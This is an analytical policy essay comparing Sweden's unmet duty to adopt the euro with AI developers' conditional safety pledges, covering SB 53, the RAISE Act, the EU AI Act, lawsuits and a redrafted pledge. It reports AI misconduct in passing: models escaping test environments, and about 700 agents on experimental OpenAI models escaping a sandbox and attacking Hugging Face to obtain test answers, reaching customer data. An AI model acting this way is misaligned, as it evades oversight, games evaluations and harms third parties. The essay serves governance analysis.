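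The lawsuit could also make it harder for companies to get the evidence that such pledges require. The best evidence that a competitor will slow down would be a detailed agreement with it, followed by regular exchanges of information, but that arrangement is also the most likely to break the law. Even a weak case could make companies more cautious about talking to competitors. They can still rely on what competitors publish and on outside evaluators, but these often leave them unsure.

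Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. The political prospects for a waiver were poor. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies.

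### Whether the November declaration triggered Appendix A

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on a highly capable model. In November the company declared that it had met the research threshold, which raised the question of whether either promise now applied.

The definition does not quite fit the declaration, which was based on future models and Anthropic's overall pace. Anthropic could argue that it has no highly capable model yet, but the first scenario also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". A company that expects its future models to double the pace of progress would have trouble denying that it will soon develop such a model, unless it expects development to take a long time.

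Even so, the rest of each condition probably does not hold. For the first scenario, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but nobody has published an assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind like METR's. For the second, it would need strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself escaped from internal test environments over the summer. On the public evidence, Anthropic has met the part of the condition that depends on its own progress, but its competitors' position means it still has no duty to delay.

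Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it agrees. In the filing that contained the declaration, it wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow, according to Zinner. The third scenario does not depend on the threshold, so it has applied since February.

Anthropic then slowed some of its work without waiting for competitors. On 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay to a new frontier model. CyberScoop describes this as a delay to the model's release, while Lifland describes it as a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The company might extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January. It had also held back some releases until it improved the classifiers that block misuse, and limited its own staff's use of one model. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using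 a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic gave up fairly little speed.

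The steps still suggest that a leading developer can slow down somewhat before its competitors do. Amodei called the delays to releases and internal use costly, and Anthropic accepted them without a matching promise from anyone. He has also ruled out going much further, writing that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to require a waiting period for every frontier developer, initially 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, roughly four times as long as the voluntary version would.

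## What happens to a pledger who does not act

Sweden has put off adopting the euro, a binding treaty duty, for 28 years, and the European Commission has never taken it to court. AI developers made their first safety pledges voluntarily, but California law now requires the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks. Officials are also investigating what some developers told the public.

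### Why the Commission has not gone to court

Article 258 of the TFEU lets the Commission act against a state that fails to fulfil a treaty obligation. The Commission first sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion that gives the state a deadline to comply. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice of the EU. Another member state can bring the case instead under Article 259. If the state ignores a judgment, the Commission can ask the Court to fine it. The procedure could therefore give Sweden a deadline for meeting its euro adoption duty, which the treaty does not set.

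Joaquín Almunia, then the commissioner for monetary affairs, told the European Parliament in October 2006 that the Commission could in theory start proceedings against states that were not preparing for the euro, according to Küchler and Kubosova, in *Almunia says ‘undesirable’ to act on Sweden’s euro refusal*. But because there was "no compulsory date" for joining, he considered proceedings neither necessary nor desirable at the time. Bernd Posselt, the German member who had raised the matter, said he could accept a state asking for five or ten years to prepare, but not one that kept quiet and did nothing. He also warned that newer members might copy Sweden. Czechia, Hungary and Poland did stay out, though for their own reasons.

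Because the duty to adopt the euro has no deadline, there is good reason not to sue Sweden for still using the krona. The lack of a deadline is a weaker reason to tolerate Sweden's central bank law, which the ECB says the country has been obliged to amend since June 1998. The Commission has enforced the rules on central banks elsewhere. In January 2012 it opened proceedings against Hungary over its central bank's independence. Hungary, which was seeking a loan from the EU and the IMF, amended the law that July.

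But winning a case about the Riksbank law would not bring Sweden into the euro, because Sweden could amend the law, stay out of ERM II and keep failing the exchange rate test. The Commission would also have to win the harder argument that Sweden must apply to ERM II, and even then the Council could not fix a conversion rate without Sweden's agreement. Louis, whom Indruchová quotes, thought that "legal weapons are not very effective against such attitudes".

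Grahnlaw (2010), a blog on EU law, asked whether all this made compliance with the treaties optional. In practice it is optional, as long as neither the Commission nor another government wants to bring a case. The Court has long held that the Commission may choose whether to sue, so a private citizen cannot force it to. The euro countries also have little to gain from a member whose voters have rejected the currency.

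### What staying out costs and saves

A state outside the euro has no say in the ECB's interest rates, because the Governing Council sets them and the state's central bank governor does not sit on it. Its government also cannot vote when the Council of the EU decides matters that concern only the euro area. This exclusion is a greater disadvantage for Denmark than for Sweden, because Denmark has to follow the ECB's interest rates closely to keep the krone steady, whereas Sweden's Riksbank sets its own.

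Borrowing costs vary too much among states outside the euro to be a general penalty for not joining. Sweden borrows more cheaply than France, which uses the euro, while Hungary and Romania pay far more than either. Each extra percentage point of interest costs a state with public debt of 70% of GDP another 0.7% of GDP a year once it has refinanced all its debt. Joining the euro would not save the full amount, because part of a higher rate compensates lenders for higher inflation.

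The main benefit of staying out of the euro is a currency that can fall in a crisis. Poland's fell in 2008 and 2009, which helped its exporters, and Poland was the only EU country whose economy grew in 2009. The Baltic states, which kept their pegs, had deep recessions. The exchange rate was only one of the differences, since Poland also had a larger home market and a smaller credit boom. A floating currency can also fall when a fall is unwelcome, as Sweden's krona did in 2023, making imports more expensive.

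States outside the euro pay nothing into the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, but they cannot borrow from it. They are also exempt from the fines that euro countries can face for excessive deficits, which is of some benefit to Hungary, Poland and Romania. In its 2026 report, the European Commission credits the euro with more stable prices, lower transaction costs and more trade, though the Commission is not a neutral judge of the currency.

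For Sweden, with low debt and low interest rates, the disadvantages of staying out of the euro are modest and mostly political. Hungary has more to gain from joining, and its new government set out to qualify although no one had sued it.

### A public finding every two years

Sweden has failed all 15 of its regular assessments since 1998, and the reports have not led it to act. Indruchová notes that in 2010 the Commission largely repeated its 2008 comments on the Riksbank law because Sweden had not changed the law.

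The reports do keep a public record of the unfulfilled duty. They show which tests a state fails and whether the obstacle is its economy or its own choices, and a government cannot avoid a bad result by declining the assessment. Reporters cover the findings. *EU countries outside the euro not yet ready to adopt it*, by Strupczewski for Reuters, appeared on the day of the 2026 report. A government that later decides to adopt the euro also has the tests already in place and knows how it measures against them.

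No official body publishes anything comparable on AI developers. The Future of Life Institute grades them against one set of criteria, but it has no legal authority over them and relies largely on what they disclose.

### What the AI laws require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. Williams and Freund write that developers' voluntary policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The American laws copied the form of those policies but let developers write the content.

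The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. It must then comply with that framework. A company that left out thresholds altogether would break the law, but it can set them as high as it likes.

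New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer can have broken it. The Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could perhaps use that power to require more of the frameworks.

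The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from those models. A provider can show that it complies by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, or in another adequate way. Signatories write a framework, define which risks they will accept, and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that definition. They send the framework and reports on their models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

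| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who writes the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the AI Office can find them inadequate |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
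| May it weaken the framework first? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must still mitigate systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

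The two state laws therefore require developers to act consistently with whatever they have published. Only the EU's law requires them to mitigate systemic risks regardless of what their frameworks say. If a company raised a threshold until no model could reach it, California would have to accept the new threshold. The Commission could investigate whether the company was still controlling the risk, and order it to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the EU market. But applying the term "systemic risk" takes a lot of judgement, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers only four months ago.

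SB 53 may let a developer act on a weaker framework before telling the public. The developer could weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change within 30 days of making it. When it released the model, it would still have to publish a report summarising the risk assessments and other steps it had taken under the framework, and it could not make misleading statements about those steps.

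The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a breach now carries a penalty and a precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one. Anthropic has kept its more ambitious safety policy separate from its compliance document, so the compliance document is the one the attorney general can enforce. But a company that would have published nothing now has to publish something and follow it.

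The penalties are small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill. New York's amendments reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Only the state can sue for these penalties, and neither law lets members of the public enforce a framework they relied on.

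The best argument for such light rules is that nobody yet knows which safeguards to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. This is a reasonable first step if the state does check, and the paper accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity to assess models.

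### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project made an early public allegation under SB 53, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports The Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

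OpenAI said it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

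Regardless of who is right about the wording, a developer that can explain what its framework means on the day of a release has less need to amend it, and an amendment would at least give outsiders two versions to compare. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty has been made public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

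### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

California said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting under its new law, SB 53, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories before passing the bill. Scott Wiener,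 the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stronger 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

State officials took action against OpenAI anyway. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding transparency from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

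Bonta brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27.

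No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta can seek more under the older laws than under SB 53. He is asking for a court order to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from them. The penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but it applies separately to each of the two defendants. If each is liable for 200 violations, the total would reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single breach. OpenAI also cannot defend its past statements by rewriting its framework now, because the deception charge concerns what it told people at the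 time.

### The Federal Trade Commission and investors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

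The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. If it did find deception, it usually could not fine a company for a first offence under its general powers, but it could obtain an order, typically lasting 20 years, and seek penalties for any breach. A developer can amend its own safety policy but not an FTC order, so an order about safety claims would bind it more tightly.

Anthropic's planned share sale creates another way to hold the company to account, because investors can sue over false or missing facts in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. A US statute protects many honest forecasts from such suits, but it excludes initial public offerings, so it would not cover the forecast behind Anthropic's November declaration.

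But securities law protects investors and does little for anyone else who relied on a pledge. A company can tell investors that it may weaken its safety policy and then lawfully weaken it. If it breaks a promise and its profits rise, its shareholders have no loss to sue over.

### Reputation

No law required Anthropic to keep its general commitment to pause, so it risked only its reputation when it dropped the commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund argue that, under the old promise, Anthropic would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators if it had released a model without adequate safeguards. They do not expect the same reaction to a risk report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead.

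Some of the reaction came nine months later, on 18 November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center for AI Safety counted over 1,000 signatures within a week (*AISN #86*, November 2026).

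Anthropic had already given its reasons for the February decision at the time. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the six-week delay to a new model. He had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the timing does not show that the statement caused the delay.

Criticism of this kind is harshest for the company that made the clearest promise. Anthropic abandoned a well-known commitment to pause, whereas a developer that never made one has nothing to retract. Mistral and Z.ai missed the Paris deadline by more than a year and attracted far less attention. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage companies to promise less, much as SB 53 does. Criticism also depends on people noticing what changed, and they are more likely to miss a loosened definition on page 20 of a policy than the removal of a commitment to pause.

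### Legal force or someone willing to use it

The euro duty has more legal force than any AI pledge because it is in a treaty, a court could rule on it, and Sweden cannot change it alone. Yet Sweden has faced less legal action over it than OpenAI has over the events of one week in July. The Commission had a suitable procedure and did not use it. Bonta had no suitable AI law and used older laws instead. On this evidence, a willing enforcer matters more than a strong legal text, at least in the short run.

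The Commission is less willing to act than Bonta because Sweden's absence from the euro does little obvious harm to anyone outside Sweden, so nobody presses the Commission to act. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim and alarmed the public, and Bonta holds an elected office. The EU also had reason to act on Hungary's central bank law in 2012, because it had a loan to protect and Hungary needed the money.

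But even a determined attorney general cannot make Anthropic restore its commitment to pause, because the company was free to withdraw it. A legal duty also remains in force when a government does not act on it. Hungary's new government could start pursuing euro adoption in 2026 without negotiating anything, since the treaty still contained the obligation, tests and procedure that its predecessors had ignored. A lapsed AI pledge leaves nothing comparable for later managers or regulators to use.

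Enforcement that begins only after someone is harmed works poorly for AI pledges, because the pledges are meant to prevent harm and a breach may hurt nobody for months. Bonta sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a hospital network or helped someone make a weapon, a court order in November would have come too late for the people they harmed.

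## How to write a conditional pledge that is harder to stall

A state can delay adopting the euro by leaving one of the entry tests unmet, and an AI developer can delay its safeguards by putting off the declaration that a threshold has been reached or by rewriting the threshold. Better drafting can make these delays harder, but each added rule also burdens those who intend to keep their pledge.

### Where the existing pledges are weak

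*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds the parties, precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, and delegation is how much authority outsiders have to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can rank high on one and low on another. The ratings below are an interpretation.

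| Pledge | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to adopt the euro | High | High for most tests, none for the date | High |
| Anthropic's old commitment to pause | Low; the board could change it | Medium | Very low |
| Anthropic's promise to match safe competitors | Low | Low | Very low |

High ratings have not been enough to bring Sweden into the euro. The treaty sets no deadline for applying to join ERM II, and this is the one gap that helps Sweden. A drafter should therefore find the step that the pledger controls and write a precise rule for it. In the AI pledges, that step is usually judging whether the condition holds.

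### A time limit and a default

A deadline makes a pledger produce something, as the Seoul deadline did, but the pledger may rush the work. According to its policy page, Anthropic finished a round of model evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month interval ended. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The company could instead have reported the delay and kept the three-month interval.

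Developers can dispute what counts as a major release, so a drafter can require a report before each one and at least every six months.

Under a default, the duty applies unless the pledger shows that it does not. Anthropic has used a mild version. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could do a junior researcher's job, and by February 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models could. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but it had also promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It therefore published a report on Opus 4.6 that did not depend on whether the model had reached the threshold.

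That default was easy to meet because it required only a document. If it had required a pause, Anthropic would have had to stop work on evidence too weak to show any danger, and would have had a strong reason to argue that the default shouldn't apply. A default suits a duty that is easy to meet or that ends after a set time.

### An assessor with access

A pledger can no longer decide for itself that its condition is unmet if an outside assessor with access to the evidence makes that judgment. METR will publish what it finds with its new employee-level access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

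METR fits that description better than Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI, which Anthropic has also brought in. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

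Access does not give an assessor a say in the decision. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a risk report, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. A third party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but does not judge the results. Letting the assessor decide would remove the conflict of interest, but a mistaken assessor could then delay a safe model.

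### Notice periods and interim steps

Anthropic can weaken its policy on the day it publishes the change. If it had to give six months' notice, the looser security standard of May 2025 could not have applied to Claude Opus 4, which came out eight days later. A notice period would also keep a bad rule in force for six months. A drafter can reduce this risk by exempting changes that make the policy stricter and letting the assessor waive the notice if the old rule proves dangerous.

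Interim steps fall due whether or not anyone agrees that the main condition holds. If the treaty had told states to apply to ERM II within five years, the Commission could have cited a specific breach by Sweden. For AI, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require its board to approve any release above a certain capability level. They expect such promises to cost relatively little. But a company can hire the staff and still lack adequate safeguards, just as a government could apply to ERM II with a budget that guarantees a refusal.

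### Why an escape clause can make a pledge last

Rosendorff and Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that an escape clause can help an agreement last. Governments that sign a trade agreement cannot foresee when an industry at home will demand protection. If they can only obey or leave, a bad enough year will make them leave. A clause that lets them suspend the promise temporarily, with a penalty, gives them a reason to stay. The penalty has to be heavy enough to discourage routine use but light enough that governments would rather accept it than quit.

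An example shows how much the price matters. Suppose the cost of keeping a pledge in any year is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the pledger would abandon the pledge for good rather than bear a cost above 70.

| Price of a one-year escape | Years kept out of five, on average | Chance the pledge survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | 1.9 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 100% |
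| 60 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 90 | 1.9 | 17% |

Without the clause, the pledger has a 0.7 probability of keeping its promise each year, so the chance that it keeps the promise for five years in a row is 0.7⁵ = 0.17. With the clause and a price of 60, it keeps the promise in 60% of years and pays in the rest. At a price of 10 it nearly always pays, and at 90 it would rather quit than pay.

If the argument is right, pledgers should occasionally use an escape clause that is neither too easy nor too burdensome to invoke, then return to the promise. Anthropic instead dropped its commitment to pause without invoking its escape clause, which covered careless competitors but not the discovery that a required safeguard was out of reach. Drafters have to anticipate the right kinds of problems as well as decide how burdensome the clause should be, and outsiders rarely know how much a pause would hurt a developer.

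### Promises that are easy to keep

A pledger can also make a pledge easy to keep by promising very little. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states may comply with most treaties because they sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were challenging scholars who had concluded from the high rate of compliance that enforcement matters little. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more profitable, so they need stronger punishment.

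Suppose a developer would gain 10 by breaking a shallow pledge and 100 by breaking a deep one, and would lose 30 to public criticism in either case. It would keep the shallow pledge and break the deep one. Its record of keeping shallow pledges is therefore weak evidence that it would keep a deep one.

A test of this would hold enforcement constant and check whether compliance falls as promises get deeper. Companies' low scores on the White House commitment to secure model weights fit the argument, though nobody has measured depth directly.

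Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to improve later ones is a recent example. Amodei said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations would follow once AI starts improving itself rapidly, so the waits would total 6 × 14 = 84 days.

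Investors did not seem to expect much of a sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though Amodei announced other measures in the same essay. The wait still requires some sacrifice, because Anthropic gives up its best research tool for two weeks whatever its rivals do.

### Anthropic's non-binding roadmap

Karnofsky prefers ambitious but achievable targets to rigid promises that distort a company's judgement. If a rule demands a lot of work for little safety, he expects staff to satisfy only its letter and to resent safety work in general. He also doubts that the threat of a pause made people act on the old policy. He thinks they acted because they knew the leadership had publicly backed a goal, and that fear of embarrassment or a poor performance review can motivate people about as well as the threat of a pause.

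Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in February 2026, puts this view into practice. It sets public goals with target dates, and all 12 goals set by its October update had one. Anthropic grades its own progress. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of goals the company has completed or significantly changed, so outsiders can see the changes.

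| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met; announced on 8 July |
| Study of working under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
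| Prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution, its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Jailbreak search that matches outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
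| Central records and AI monitoring of internal development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI | 15 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The target dates for six of the goals had passed by 5 December. Anthropic counts five of those goals as met, one after an extension of four and a half months, and it retired the sixth. It met a seventh goal early.

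Some of these goals required little. Anthropic was "highly confident" of finishing the data retention report. It could satisfy the follow-up step by announcing that it would set no new goal, and it did so. It can meet the January goal on the pace of AI by explaining why it has no proposal.

The jailbreak goal was more ambitious. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it and called it a research problem. The company tested its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking a day or two rather than weeks or months. Anthropic designed and graded the test itself, but it published enough detail for others to ask sensible questions.

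The retired goal is a more awkward case. Anthropic had said its existing practices were already fairly similar to what the goal required, yet it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. Dropping a redundant check is the kind of flexibility Karnofsky wants. But Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its deadline and did not set a new alignment goal with a date to replace it.

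The dates were also too late for the event they were meant to precede. In its roadmap, Anthropic expected to meet most of its goals by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. It declared its research threshold met on 10 November, seven weeks before the monitoring and attack investigation goals were due. The declaration was based on future models, so the company may still finish in time.

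Anthropic can miss every goal in the roadmap and still release its next model. The roadmap is a good way to get safety work done, and its public log is better than anything in the old policy, but the roadmap does not replace a rule about when to stop.

### Redrafting the competitor clause

Karnofsky's argument is stronger against fixed safeguards than against fixed procedures. Nobody in 2023 could say which security measures would be feasible three years later. Developers need much less foresight to set rules for who judges the evidence, by when, and what happens if the answer is unclear.

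Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures currently applies only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones have contained catastrophic risk. Here is an illustrative redraft, which Anthropic has not adopted:

1. Once Anthropic or METR concludes that Anthropic has met the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic will not train or release a more capable model until METR accepts its argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
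2. This duty applies unless METR finds that a competitor has met the same threshold, or will within six months, without containing the risk.
3. METR will publish its findings on competitors within 45 days of the conclusion in paragraph 1, and then every 1 March and 1 September.
4. If METR cannot tell whether competitors have contained the risk, the duty lapses 90 days after that conclusion. It resumes if a later review finds that they all have.
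5. Anthropic may suspend the duty for 90 days at a time if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve and publish their reasons. For the first 60 days of each suspension, it will not use its newest model to develop others.
6. Anthropic will give METR employee-level access and, by 1 February 2027, a draft of its safety argument. If METR withdraws, the Trust will appoint a replacement within 30 days.
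7. A change that weakens this clause takes effect 180 days after Anthropic publishes it.

The redraft uses Anthropic's own safety argument as the standard for judging the company, because Anthropic cannot match safeguards it cannot see. The biggest change is to what happens when the evidence is missing.

| What the evidence shows about competitors | Present clause | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| All have contained the risk | Anthropic must match them, and delay until it can | Anthropic waits until METR accepts its argument |
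| Unclear | No duty | Anthropic waits up to 90 days |
| At least one has not | No duty | No duty |

If the redraft had been in force when Anthropic made its declaration on 10 November 2026, METR would have had to report by 25 December. With so little evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, METR would probably have said that it could not tell. Anthropic would then have had to wait until 8 February 2027, unless METR accepted its argument sooner. That wait would have been about twice as long as the six-week delay Anthropic chose.

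### How a developer could still stall

A determined developer could submit a weak argument and let the 90 days run out. It could release a series of small updates and deny that any of them was "more capable", or call a training run an experiment. It could also use repeated suspensions. Four in a row would cover 360 days. The developer would have to keep its newest model out of research for 240 of those days (60 per suspension), but it could use its second-newest model instead.

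The notice period also has a gap. A company that expects to reach the threshold next summer could publish a weaker clause this winter, when few people are paying attention, and the 180 days would end before it reached the threshold.

Competitors could exploit the redraft as well. A competitor with poor safeguards would do best to refuse METR access, because an unclear finding holds Anthropic back for 90 days, whereas a finding of poor safeguards would let Anthropic proceed immediately. Anthropic cannot fix this alone. Amodei wants the law to provide for embedded evaluators, and a requirement covering every frontier developer would stop competitors from keeping evaluators out.

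### What the redraft would cost an honest developer

A false alarm could delay an honest developer by three months. Scaling up Lifland's estimate for the six-week delay suggests that a 90-day halt would postpone dangerous capabilities by only four to six days, though halting all training of more capable models should postpone them somewhat longer than delaying one model would. Most of the benefit would have to come from the safety argument that the developer prepared during the halt.

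METR would also struggle to assess the whole field in the 45 days the redraft allows, since it needed about 11 weeks to assess Anthropic alone, with the company's help. An overstretched assessor would often report that it cannot tell, and that finding would make Anthropic wait without benefiting anyone. Using METR also carries a legal risk, because the subscribers suing the developers might portray it as a channel through which competitors coordinate a slowdown.

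The redraft would also bring back some of the pressure that Karnofsky described. If Anthropic's November declaration had automatically stopped its training for up to 90 days, the company would have had a strong reason to wait for clearer evidence. METR could have declared the threshold met instead, but it had considered it only plausible that the summer's models had crossed it. If early warning matters more than the delay, a limit of 30 days would be better than 90.
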